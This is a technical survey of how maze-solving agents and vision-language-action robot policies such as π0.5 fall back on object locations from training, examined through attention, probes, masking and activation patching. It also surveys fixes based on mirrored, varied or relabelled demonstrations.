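Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to that corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents more closely. Its training mazes had the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares.

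The test used about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent can't pick up the cheese on its way to the corner in such a maze, so the test avoids CoinRun's problem of accidental successes. Although the agent was drawn to the corner, it reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

Which cue the agent followed was partly predictable. Predictions based on three distances, including the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, were correct 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, so cheese that looks close seems to attract the agent. Similarly, π0.5 was more likely to find an object at the table if it had moved only a little.

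The researchers then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it produces 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In eleven of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese.

Researchers tested whether the channels' values affected the agent's choices by replacing them with values from another maze. When the cheese in that maze was in a different place, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's position.

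The researchers also raised just one of the 32,768 values at this stage of the network to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

They could also adjust the agent's attraction to the cheese and to the top-right corner separately. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted one set of values from the other to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" strengthened the pull of the corner, but subtracting the vector didn't weaken that pull.

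The corner may override the cheese's location at a later stage of the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project posted on the Alignment Forum, examined the last of the network's image-processing layers. Many channels there correspond to a direction of movement, such as up or right. When the cheese was outside the top-right region, these channels often indicated the route to the corner instead. An agent can therefore carry information about where the cheese is and still go to where it was during training.

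## Finding the cue inside the model

Suppose two robots return to slot three after someone swaps the sugar and the salt. The first can no longer connect the word "sugar" with the jar in its camera picture. The second finds the sugar correctly, but something else in the network has more influence on the arm. A swap test gives the same result for both, although only the first still has to learn to find the sugar.

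Researchers tell these cases apart by examining a network's internal states, the numbers it computes between its inputs and its output. Information about the sugar's place is *encoded* if someone can recover it from those states. The policy *uses* the information if changing it changes where the arm goes. The information is *overridden* if the policy uses it but another influence usually outweighs it.

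Most VLAs use a type of network called a transformer. It divides the camera picture into small square patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, and it represents each of these *tokens* by a list of numbers. It then updates the lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a token takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights, called *attention*, are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

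Here $q_i$ (the query) comes from the token that receives information, $k_j$ (the key) comes from a token that supplies it, and *d* is the length of both lists. The weights for each receiving token add up to 1. If token *i* is the word "sugar" and token *j* is a patch showing the sugar jar, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of the word's attention that goes to that patch. The patch then supplies a third list, its value, multiplied by that weight.

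In π0.5, image and instruction tokens can all take information from one another. A separate set of action tokens draws on both and produces the motion.

### Attention from a name to an object

Zhang and colleagues moved nine objects in LIBERO scenes and measured the attention from each object's name to the patches that showed it. They divided the result by the average for the whole image, so a value of 1 means the object received average attention. As a control, they measured attention to the same patches when the instruction named a different object.

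| Model | Under the object's own name | Under another object's name |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.38 | 1.30 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| SmolVLA | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| π0-FAST | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| π0 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The control matters because a brightly coloured bottle might attract attention regardless of the instruction. In OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, the name makes almost no difference. In π0.5, it makes a large difference, and attention also leaves the training position. For eight of the nine objects, at most 2% of the name's attention stayed there after the move. For the ninth, a wine bottle, the share on its new position rose from 0% to 30%.

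The three π models all build on PaliGemma, a pretrained vision-language model whose attention also moves with the object. Zhang and colleagues checked each model after general robot training but before training on LIBERO. At that stage, attention still followed the object in π0.5 but no longer did in π0 and π0-FAST, so the LIBERO demonstrations can't have caused the difference. Extra training on web data may have helped π0.5 keep the pattern, but the models differ in other ways too.

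A model can attend to the right object without reaching for it. In the five scenes where only the request changed, π0.5's attention from the name to the requested object was 4.50 times the image average, but the gripper closed first on that object in only 2 of 200 episodes. (The patches are weighted differently here, so 4.50 isn't comparable with 6.38.) Attention to whatever stood where that object had been in training was also high, at 2.30 times the average.

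The action tokens' attention to the requested object falls as the gripper gets farther from it, while the name's attention to the object stays high. This would explain why an arm can correct for a small displacement but ignore a large one.

Attention is weak evidence on its own, since a large weight can carry information that makes no difference to the motion.

### Reading the request from internal states

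A *linear probe* tests whether information is encoded. The researcher freezes the policy, records its internal states for many inputs, and trains a simple classifier to predict something from them, such as which object the instruction named. If *x* is a recorded state, the classifier computes a score for each object and picks the highest:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \,(xW + b)_c$$

Only *W* and *b* are trained. The classifier is kept this simple so that it can't do much work of its own.

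In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two of the models that had mostly kept going to the original target when the request changed. They paired each of ten LIBERO scenes and six real scenes with six possible requests, giving 60 LIBERO combinations and 36 real ones. At each layer, they averaged the states of the instruction's tokens and trained one probe to predict the requested object and another to predict the scene.

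On combinations held back from training, the probes recovered the requested object with "essentially perfect accuracy", and the scene almost as reliably. This was true in simulation and on the real arm, before and after the models had learned the tasks. The model still encoded the request when the arm went to the wrong object.

This finding is limited because the probe could have succeeded just by detecting which word was in the instruction. All the instructions were the same sentence with a different object name, and the probe received the states of that sentence's own tokens. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model had identified the object itself.

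Comparing the object's influence with the scene's is more informative. Jiang and colleagues broke the variation in π0.5's instruction states into 12 components and measured how much of each depended on the scene and how much on the requested object. After training on LIBERO, the scene's share was larger and the object's smaller in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onward. This fits their π0.5 keeping to the scene's usual target, though they don't claim that one caused the other.

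A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues trained a probe to estimate how much of a task remained from π0.5's states, and it explained 95% of the variation (*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, 2026). Probes trained on shuffled labels did far worse, which rules out simple memorisation. Jiang and colleagues do not describe this check for their own probes.

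But when Bhardwaj and colleagues changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", the probe's estimate of progress hardly moved. The probe had apparently learned to judge progress from the picture alone.

They then tested whether the policy used the signal. At the lowest layer of the language network, they shifted the state so that the probe would predict 20% more progress. Probes at later layers detected no change, and the policy's motion did not become more like the motion expected later in the task. Another kind of edit might have had an effect, but this one shows that a signal can be easy to read without affecting what the policy does.

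Chen and colleagues tested whether π0.5's internal states reveal what the arm is about to do. They took 45 episodes in which a changed instruction had led the model to perform another task from its training. For each, they compared the state that the action tokens draw on with the states produced by the ten training instructions in the same scene. The task the arm performed was the closest match in 34 cases and among the closest three in 43. Comparing only the wording of the instructions gave the right task in 22 cases, so the state contains more than a record of similar words. When the comparison of states mixed different scenes, the number of correct closest matches fell to 7.

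The mistaken choice is therefore visible before the arm finishes carrying it out. Finding out what produces the choice requires interfering with the network.

### Blocking one route at a time

An instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens in two ways:

- **The image route.** Image tokens take in the instruction, and the action tokens then draw on the image tokens. Along this route, the word "sugar" can mark the patches that show the sugar.
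- **The direct route.** The action tokens draw on the instruction tokens themselves.

Zhang and colleagues blocked each route with a *mask*, which sets chosen attention weights to zero in every layer but leaves the picture and the instruction unchanged. They also checked that each mask worked. For example, with the image route blocked, rearranging the words of the instruction did not change the image tokens.

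The possible explanations predict different results. If π0.5 locates the object but never uses the information, blocking the image route should change nothing. If it does use the information, blocking that route should reduce the number of reaches. If the direct route pulls the arm towards the training place, blocking the direct route should increase the number of reaches.

They ran 200 episodes for each condition on the five Object tasks with swapped positions. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

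| Route blocked | Requested object | Its training place | The suite's other training place | Elsewhere | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Image | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

The "requested object" column uses the conservative criterion, which counts only three of the five tasks, so no row could exceed 120. In those three tasks, blocking the direct route raised the rate from 24% to 53%.

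Blocking the image route eliminated all 29 reaches, so the information π0.5 takes from the picture about the named object must already have been moving the arm. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the reaches and nearly halved the returns to the training place, so that route was counteracting the information from the picture. With both blocked, only four reaches remained, so the additional reaches depended on the image route and weren't just the result of the arm wandering more widely. π0.5 encodes and uses the object's location, but the direct route usually overrides it. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave 35 reaches with nothing blocked, none with the image route blocked and 71 with the direct route blocked.

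In the last row, both routes are blocked, so no part of the instruction can affect the motion. The gripper still closed at one of the suite's two training places in 160 of 200 episodes. The scene alone evidently draws the arm to familiar places, which may be why 61 episodes still ended at the training place without the direct route.

In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. In the larger repeat, it did so in 249 of 250 episodes without the direct route and 213 of 250 without the image route, with most of the misses in a single task. Either route is usually enough when the object hasn't moved, because both lead to the same place. These results also show that the masks don't simply disable the arm.

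Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier study, *VLA-Trace* (2026), also found that LIBERO success barely fell when the action tokens lost direct access to the instruction. In that study, disrupting the exchange between image and instruction could reduce success far more. The two studies may have blocked different amounts of that exchange.

The cuts also show why attention share is a poor measure of influence. Jiang and colleagues calculated how much each kind of token contributes to π0.5's action tokens by multiplying attention by the information transmitted. Instruction tokens supplied about 26% to 28% on LIBERO, a contribution that Jiang and colleagues call weak and say helps to characterise the failure. But removing direct access to the instruction changed almost nothing in familiar scenes and improved the results after a swap, so giving the instruction a larger share could make the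 arm return to the old place more often.

π0 gave a different result. Blocking the direct route left it closing at the training place in 198 of 200 episodes. There was apparently no correct location for the direct route to override, which agrees with π0's low attention from names to objects.

### What the direct route carries

If the direct route carries the instruction shortcut, sending a false instruction along it should move the arm to the location associated with that instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the image tokens and the action tokens different instructions.

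The first test used alphabet soup in a swapped position. When the action tokens received the soup instruction as usual, the gripper reached for the soup in 21 of 50 episodes and closed where the soup had been during training in the other 29. When the tokens received another object's instruction, or nothing, it reached for the soup in 41 episodes and closed at the training position in 9.

In the orange juice task, the researchers gave the action tokens an instruction for another object, whose training place was elsewhere. The gripper then closed at that object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never closed there when the action tokens received the juice instruction or no instruction. When the image tokens received no instruction, the arm reached that place in all 50 episodes if the action tokens received the other object's instruction, and in 30 if they received none.

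So the direct route can carry a place associated with a request. But in each of these tasks, only one of the two instructions consistently drew the arm to the place associated with that instruction in training.

The location also does not seem to reach the action tokens through the object's name alone. Hiding only the name from the action tokens barely changed the number of reaches, which was 30. Instruction tokens take in information from one another, so the rest of the instruction may already contain the request by the time the action tokens draw on it. But hiding only the name from the image tokens eliminated every reach, as did blocking the whole image route.

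### Copying a state from another run

Unlike a mask, which removes information, *activation patching* replaces it by copying an internal state from one run of the network into another. If the arm then acts as it would have in the first run, the copied state contains something that affects its choice. Researchers used this method on the maze-solving network when they replaced its record of the cheese.

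Chen and colleagues copied states between tasks in the Object suite. For example, when the robot's task was to fetch soup, they replaced the state that the policy's action component draws on with one taken from the start of the milk task. They did this every time the policy computed its next motion, and left the table, the instruction and the network's parameters unchanged. They tested all 50 combinations in which the other task's object was also on the table, with four trials each. The controls kept the original task's state.

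| Result | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the other task's object | 109 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| The same, in the controls | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Combinations redirected in all four trials | 25 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Combinations redirected in none | 21 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Other task completed | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

No trial finished the new task, because the copied state was fixed at the first moment of the milk task. The action component kept receiving a scene in which nothing had moved. That can be enough to move the arm in the right direction, but it doesn't show the gripper approaching the milk carton. This would also explain why completions of the original task fell from 200 to zero.

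The experiment proves that the copied state affects where the arm goes, but not that it directs the arm to look for milk. The state also contained the milk scene, with the milk at its training place, so the arm may have gone to that place and ended up nearer the milk only because of the layout. An earlier experiment by Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) supports this possibility. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) reports that copied states in that experiment redirected a robot's movement to the donor task's location.

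The all-or-nothing pattern also hints at this. In 20 of the suite's 50 combinations, both objects have the same training place, so a copied place would give the arm no new destination. A similar number of combinations resisted redirection, 21 for one model and 19 for the other. This may be a coincidence, since every combination showed at least a slightly larger shift towards the other object than its control did. Checking whether the combinations that resisted redirection are the ones with a shared training place would show whether it is.

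Chen and colleagues separated the instruction from the picture in two smaller tests. For a single computation, they kept the Goal scene the same and copied in only a state produced by a different instruction. The change in the predicted motion was closer to the demonstrated motion for that instruction than to the demonstrated motions for other tasks (average similarity 0.44 versus 0.18, where 1 means the same direction).

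One test used recordings from a real robot arm and replaced either the part of the model's internal state that corresponds to the instruction or the part that corresponds to the picture. Replacing the instruction's part redirected the predicted motion in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about one fifth for the picture's part. But two of the three models tested had learned from deliberately varied layouts, and they gave similar results. Strong influence from the instruction is therefore not in itself a sign of a shortcut, since a policy that looks for the sugar also has to respond to the word "sugar".

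### Separating the object from its place

In work posted in October 2026, Swann and colleagues designed a way to tell what kind of information a copied state contains. They studied π0.5 and two other open VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, using 13 pairs of household objects on a real table.

In the jar example, the original run has the sugar on the left and the salt on the right, and the request is for sugar, so the arm should go left. The researchers copy a state from one of three donor runs into this run. The table shows where the arm should then go, depending on what the state contains.

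| Content of the copied state | Donor: jars exchanged, salt requested | Donor: same layout, salt requested | Donor: jars exchanged, sugar requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object to take | right | right | left |
| Where each object is | right | left | right |
| Where to reach | left | right | right |

No two rows are the same, so the three results together identify the content. To measure each result, Swann and colleagues calculated how far the copied state moved the predicted path from the original one towards the path for the other object:

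$$E = \frac{\langle \tau_{\text{patched}} - \tau_{\text{original}},\; \tau_{\text{other}} - \tau_{\text{original}} \rangle}{\lVert \tau_{\text{other}} - \tau_{\text{original}} \rVert^2}$$

Each *τ* is a path written as a list of positions. If *E* is 0, the copy had no effect in that direction, and if *E* is 1, it moved the path all the way.

In the early layers, the object's name determined which object to take, and the image tokens determined where each object was. Later layers contained a place to reach for, which passed to the action component mostly through a narrow band of layers. In π0.5, copying what passed through three neighbouring layers gave an *E* above 0.7 when the donor's target was in a different place. When the donor requested the other jar but its target was in the same place, *E* never exceeded 0.022 in any model. The action component therefore seems to receive a destination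 rather than an object's name.

When two runs had identical pictures but different requests, copying π0.5's middle-layer image tokens from one run to the other redirected the arm. Those tokens must therefore have contained information about the request, which supports Zhang and colleagues' image route.

Swann and colleagues found that later instruction tokens also contain the target's current place, which complicates the idea that the direct route bypasses the picture. Copying those tokens redirected the arm even when the words were the same and only the jars' places had changed. In MolmoAct2, four tokens in one layer, one of them a full stop, accounted for 89% of the effect of copying all the text. Blocking the direct route in π0.5 may therefore remove some correct information along with the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues' counts show that the route's net effect was harmful after a swap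 in the LIBERO version of the model, but not that everything on the route was harmful.

Swann and colleagues studied a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of real-robot demonstrations, and analysed only the first moment of each episode. Their results show how a model can combine a request and a picture to produce a destination, but they did not test a model that had learned to return to an old place.

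### Differences between objects, models and masks

The evidence that π0.5 finds an object but that this information is then overridden doesn't apply to every object. Zhang and colleagues compared the attention an object receives under its own name with the most it receives under any other name. The alphabet soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice each received more attention under their own names in all ten frames examined, while the barbecue sauce received less in all ten. Guidance that strengthened the image route or weakened the direct one improved reaching for the soup and the butter but not for the sauce.

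Jiang and colleagues show one example in which π0.5's attention stayed on the original object after the request changed. The new request was for barbecue sauce, so both teams may have found the same weakness, and the example may not contradict the attention results as it seems to.

Even without a reliable link to the name, π0.5 reached the barbecue sauce in half the trials when it had moved only 12 cm.

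The same masks also can't be used on every model. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, image tokens receive no information from the instruction, so there is no such route through them to block. A researcher would have to look for the target's location in the later text tokens.

Masks and copied states put a network into conditions that never occurred in training, and the resulting behaviour can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0's image route, its task completions after a swap rose from 0 to 22 of 200, but only because the arm had begun to visit the suite's other training place. In two of the five tasks, the swap happened to have put the requested object there. By the conservative criterion, the arm still reached none of the requested objects.

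## Repair by changing the demonstrations

The most direct way to repair reliance on location is to record demonstrations in which reaching for an object's usual place would be wrong. The demonstrations must pair the same instruction with visibly different scenes that call for different actions, such as "fetch the sugar" with the sugar in slot one in some demonstrations and in slot two in others.

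The demonstrations need to vary both the requests and the layout. Let *G* be the slot the arm should reach for, *ℓ* the request and *s* the picture. If $I(G;\ell \mid s)$ is zero, the request adds no information about the slot beyond what the picture provides, so the policy can ignore the request. If $I(G;s \mid \ell)$ is zero, the picture adds no information beyond what the request provides, so the policy can choose a slot without using the picture.

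| Demonstrations on the jar shelf | $I(G;\ell \mid s)$ | $I(G;s \mid \ell)$ | Shortcut that still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sugar, always in slot three | 0 bits | 0 bits | Both |
| All four jars, each in its own slot | 2 bits | 0 bits | Instruction shortcut |
| Only sugar, in every slot equally often | 0 bits | 2 bits | Ignoring the request |
| All four jars, fully shuffled | 2 bits | 2 bits | Neither |

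Four jars can be arranged in only 24 ways, so even a policy trained on the last kind of data could memorise the right slot for every layout and request without learning to find sugar in a new layout.

### Scattering the objects

The most discouraging evidence comes from Emukpere and colleagues, who retrained policies on increasingly scattered objects. Their simulated arm had to grasp an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. At the first three levels, each object had its own region of the table:

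- **Small jitter:** regions of 4 by 6 cm, about as narrow as LIBERO's.
- **Medium jitter:** regions of 8 by 12 cm.
- **Large jitter:** regions of 12 by 16 cm.
- **Full random:** any object anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm table.

Reinforcement-learning agents that received the exact object positions produced the demonstrations, which made it practical to record up to 100,000. In 100 test episodes, the researchers recorded how often the arm held the requested object at the end (*success*) and how often it grasped any object (*grasp-anything*). *Reach* here means that the gripper ends within 5 cm of the requested object, a looser test than the first close.

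| SmolVLA trained on | Demonstrations | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jitter | Similar to LIBERO | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Medium jitter | 500 | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Medium jitter | 1,000 | 42% | 54% | 100% |
| Large jitter | 1,000 | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Large jitter | 5,000 | 48% | 55% | 100% |
| Full random | 10,000 | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Full random | 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 4% |

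The paper gives the middle levels as 42% and 48% in one place and 37% and 41% in another because the figures come from datasets of different sizes. With 100,000 demonstrations at both levels, π0.5's success falls from 18% with large jitter to 6% with full random placement. Mixing dataset sizes makes the drop look smaller, from 10% to 6%, because the 10% comes from only 1,000 demonstrations.

The three scores also show that choosing the wrong object doesn't explain most of the decline at the middle levels, where SmolVLA nearly always ended near the requested object but grasped nothing about half the time. It must also have used its camera, since a blind lookup aimed at the middle of each large-jitter region would end within 5 cm of the object in at most about half the trials.

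With full random placement, SmolVLA's arm got near the requested object only 4% of the time. A policy that went to one of the five objects at random would have done so 20% of the time. With a single object on the table, SmolVLA succeeded 15% of the time. Emukpere and colleagues take the drop from 15% with one object to 2% with five as evidence that choosing the target is the main problem. Choosing the target is probably part of the problem, but SmolVLA failed 85% of the time even with one object, so it hadn't learned to grasp across the whole table either.

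The finding that ten times more data brought no gain needs a similar qualification. The default training run had 30,000 updates, each using 128 examples at this level, for a total of 3.84 million. The largest dataset had 100,000 demonstrations, each lasting 2.5 seconds at 20 steps a second, for a total of 5 million examples. If the largest run used the default length, it ended before the policy had seen all of its data once.

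The results on held-out object-region pairings are harder to dismiss, because the objects moved only slightly within their regions. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, and the held-out test placed it in the other two. On familiar pairings, SmolVLA reached the requested object in every episode and succeeded in 44%. On held-out pairings, it reached the requested object in 2% of episodes and never succeeded, though the arm still grasped something in 31%.

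If SmolVLA had simply memorised one place for each name, it would have reached the object in only about a third of the familiar pairings. It was therefore using the picture to choose among three regions, but that ability didn't extend to the other two. It may have used the loophole described above. If each region holds one object, five objects with three permitted regions each can form at most 19 layouts, which is few enough to memorise.

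### Mirrored demonstrations

Chen and colleagues got much better results by adding a few deliberate alternatives to each demonstration. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, works as follows in simulation:

1. **Change the scene.** Take a recorded demonstration and mirror the objects left to right, front to back or both. In some tasks, also shift them. The robot stays where it is.
2. **Transform the motion.** Apply the same change to the gripper's path, and keep the commands that open and close it.
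3. **Replay the motion.** A controller follows the new path in the changed scene and records how the gripper actually moves. The arm has to bend differently to follow a mirrored path, so simply reversing the recorded commands might not work.
4. **Keep what succeeds.** Discard any replay that fails to complete the task.
5. **Train on both versions together.** Put the original and its counterpart, which share an instruction, into the same update.

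A pair consists of one instruction *ℓ*, two scenes *s* and *s′*, and the actions *a* and *a′* that they require. The loss over the collection of pairs $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(\ell,s,s',a,a')\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\,L_\theta(s,\ell,a) + L_\theta(s',\ell,a')\,\big]$$

where $L_\theta$ is the ordinary imitation loss. The formula adds no new penalty and only determines which examples appear together. A change to the network that favours one fixed destination will help with one half of the pair and hurt with the other.

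Chen and colleagues trained three versions of π0.5 to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the pairing. All three were trained for the same number of steps, with 64 examples per update. The table shows success after swaps, averaged over three training runs.

| Suite | Original data | With mirrored and shifted data | With the data and the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
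| Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| Mean | 36% | 56% | 59% |

About 20 of the 23 points gained came from the data. The pairing added 2 to 5 points on three suites and none on the Object suite.

The swapped test layouts weren't copies of the new training layouts, since even the closest match was 6.4 cm away, averaged over the objects and fixtures in a scene. But the gain depends on how the model is trained. These versions kept the language part of π0.5 fixed. When the researchers trained the whole model, it scored only 35.8% on Goal, compared with 34.2% for the released π0.5.

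The policy also improved only on distinctions that the new data contained. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial suite, the released π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 trials, while the retrained version did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a new object, both versions still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training had asked for the same kind of bowl, so training never required the policy to use the object's name.

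More practice in the training scenes didn't make up for the missing demonstrations. After the same round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded success in those scenes, the ordinary policy scored 22.4% on Object swaps and the policy trained with mirrored and shifted data scored 68.6%. Each score comes from a single run.

On the real UR5e arm, Chen and colleagues compared their single-layout policy with two others that also learned from 400 demonstrations. For these two, people physically set up four layouts and gave 25 demonstrations for each of four objects in each layout.

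| Test on the real arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original positions | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Unseen positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Swapped objects | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

The swap results for the multi-layout policies come from the versions trained without the overlapping layout. The benefit of varied layouts is far too large to be chance. The benefit of pairing is less certain, since the difference between 30 and 35 successes in 40 trials could easily be chance.

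CALVIN's original demonstrations include the same instructions in scenes with drawers, switches and buttons in different places. Pairing those demonstrations raised the share of completed five-task chains from 58% to 76% without new data. This result comes from a single training run, and the score doesn't show whether the arm got better at choosing between objects.

### When the picture doesn't show the difference

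In an early version of the method, tested on the Object suite alone, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes only front to back. This changed the required motion but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the camera image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Their explanation is that the policy had learned two different motions for the same instruction, but its input didn't show which one applied. Mirroring left to right kept success at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-to-back mirror brought it to 97%, which supports this explanation. The same problem would arise with a jar shelf if the labels faced away from the camera.

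However, clear pictures didn't make the model choose the right object reliably in those trial runs. With the constructions that preserved ordinary performance, it succeeded after a swap only 1% to 8% of the time. Success was 71% with similar data in the main experiment, where the model learned all four suites together and the researchers trained different parts of it. It's impossible to tell from those runs which difference mattered.

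### Why variety failed in one study and worked in the other

| | Emukpere and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | SmolVLA, and π0.5 at the two hardest levels | π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 |
| Vision network of π0.5 | Fixed | Trained |
| Layouts | Separate regions, or new random positions in every episode | The original plus a few mirrored or shifted versions |
| Demonstrators | Reinforcement-learning agents | People, plus replayed motions in simulation |
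| Task | Grasp one of five objects | Mostly pick an object up and put it somewhere |

SmolVLA's held-out pairings and the UR5e swap are the closest comparison. In both, each object had stood in three places during training, and the test put it in a place where only other objects had stood. SmolVLA never succeeded, while the paired π0.5 succeeded in all 20 trials. The number of training places therefore can't explain the difference by itself.

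Model size may explain part of it, since SmolVLA is much smaller than π0.5. But π0.5 also did badly with full random placement in the study by Emukpere and colleagues, who trained only its action component. Perhaps a fixed vision network can't learn to pass on the object details that the arm needs. The GR00T results fit that guess. Its vision network was also fixed, and the new data raised its success on Object swaps only from 0% to 7%. Neither study tested the idea directly.

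When objects are placed randomly over a whole table, the arm also has to learn many more motions than it does with four layouts. Emukpere and colleagues' policy could barely grasp a single object under those conditions, so it may have needed longer training before its choice of object could improve, though this too is conjecture.

π0.5 doesn't always fail with random layouts. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, posted October 2026) trained it on a real robot with 500 demonstrations of moving a named object into a named container. Each layout drew six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items, so combinations rarely repeated. With ordinary training, the policy succeeded in 42% of 50 new layouts, which is modest but much better than 6%.

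A useful next experiment would be to train π0.5, including its vision network, for several passes over the fully random placements. Recording where the gripper first closes would then show whether the robot chose the wrong object or grasped the right one poorly.

### New requests in old scenes

Another approach targets the scene shortcut by keeping the scene and changing the request, so the policy can no longer infer the task from the picture. But nobody recorded what the robot should do for the new request.

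*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates actions for requests that the original recordings don't include. Suppose a recording shows an arm starting to fetch the sugar. Given the picture, a vision-language model generates the alternative request "fetch the rice", along with a simpler command such as "move to the rice". A second policy, trained on simple commands, supplies the first part of the new motion. The training data then contain the same picture with two requests, each paired with its own action.

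The aim is to increase how much the instruction *ℓ* reveals about the action *a*, given the observation *o*. If $\ell^a$ is the simple command, then

$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \;\ge\; H(\ell^a \mid o) - H(\ell^a \mid \ell, o)$$

The inequality holds because the command depends only on the motion, so it can't carry more information about the instruction than the motion does. The right-hand side grows when each picture is paired with many different commands and each instruction clearly implies one of them.

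Human judges found about 70% of the new navigation labels accurate. Despite the errors, a model trained on them navigated 27% better than one trained on standard labels. On a table-top arm, new labels doubled the success rate when other objects were present. Without other objects, the two models did about equally well, as expected if the picture alone already identified the task.

But CAST doesn't move any jars. If rice is in slot four in every picture, the new data still fit the rule "rice means slot four". If the second policy has also learned that rule, it will add the same mistake to the training data.

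In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) give the policy a new combination of familiar steps and train its internal summary of the required step to produce the right motion in a recording where someone performed that step, so they don't have to invent an action. This improved success on new combinations in two simulated benchmarks, but every step must appear somewhere in the demonstrations.

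Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, use mismatched requests as examples of what not to do. They pair a recorded motion with the wrong instruction, train a network to recognise such mismatches, and use its scores as a reward for further training on the same recordings. On LIBERO-PRO's position changes, success was higher than π0.5's on every suite:

| Suite | π0.5 | CounterAlign |
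|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 53% | 60% |
| Object | 19% | 51% |
| Goal | 29% | 41% |
| Long | 6% | 11% |

The Object result is surprising because the method adds no new layouts. One possible explanation for it is that the suite's requested objects share two places in training. When a recording of the arm taking soup from one of these places is relabelled "butter", it becomes an example of the wrong motion for butter when the butter is elsewhere. Such examples would contradict a fixed link between butter and its usual place. Kondoh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

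### Editing or removing recordings

Editing images takes less work than recording new demonstrations, if the original motion remains correct. In an experiment with a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues generated images of each scene from the other camera viewpoint. Success with swapped viewpoints rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 75% when they recorded a third object from both viewpoints.

Another repair is to exchange objects between images, so that an object no longer always appears in the same surroundings. In one study that did this, human-scored reliance on the shortcut fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot arm. In simulation, where the study focused on shortcut behaviour rather than success, reliance fell only from 1.0 to 0.68.

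For the jars, an editor could swap the salt and sugar labels in every frame of a recording of the arm fetching salt from slot one, then change the request to "sugar". The motion would still be right if the jars are the same shape. But the labels must be consistent across all camera views, or the agent could learn to rely on traces of the editing.

PerturBot also edits images, but to fix a different fault. It inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's view, away from the gripper's path. It adds more detailed instructions and segments of random or failed motion relabelled with what the arm did. Together, these changes raised success from 42% to 84%, while doubling the ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48%. The rate at which the arm took a distractor placed near the wrist camera fell from 68% to 20%.

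The edits did not help when the researchers inserted objects anywhere in the view, including in the gripper's path; success was 40%. The layouts in this experiment already varied, so the results don't show whether the method would break an agent's association between an object's name and a location.

Removing demonstrations can help when the data contain some counterexamples, but not when the object is in the same place in every demonstration. *CUPID* (2025) reports a test in which a robot pulled books from a shelf using one of two motions, each of which usually appeared with a particular background colour. The method identified the demonstrations that contributed most to failures and rebalanced the data, after which the policy succeeded 84% of the time.

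### A plan for 400 jar demonstrations

The plan below spreads the recordings over many layouts and reserves some pairings of item and slot for the test. The recordings never have salt in slot two, flour in slot one, sugar in slot four or rice in slot three, which leaves nine of the 24 possible layouts.

| Slot one | Slot two | Slot three | Slot four |
|---|---|---|---|
| salt | flour | sugar | rice |
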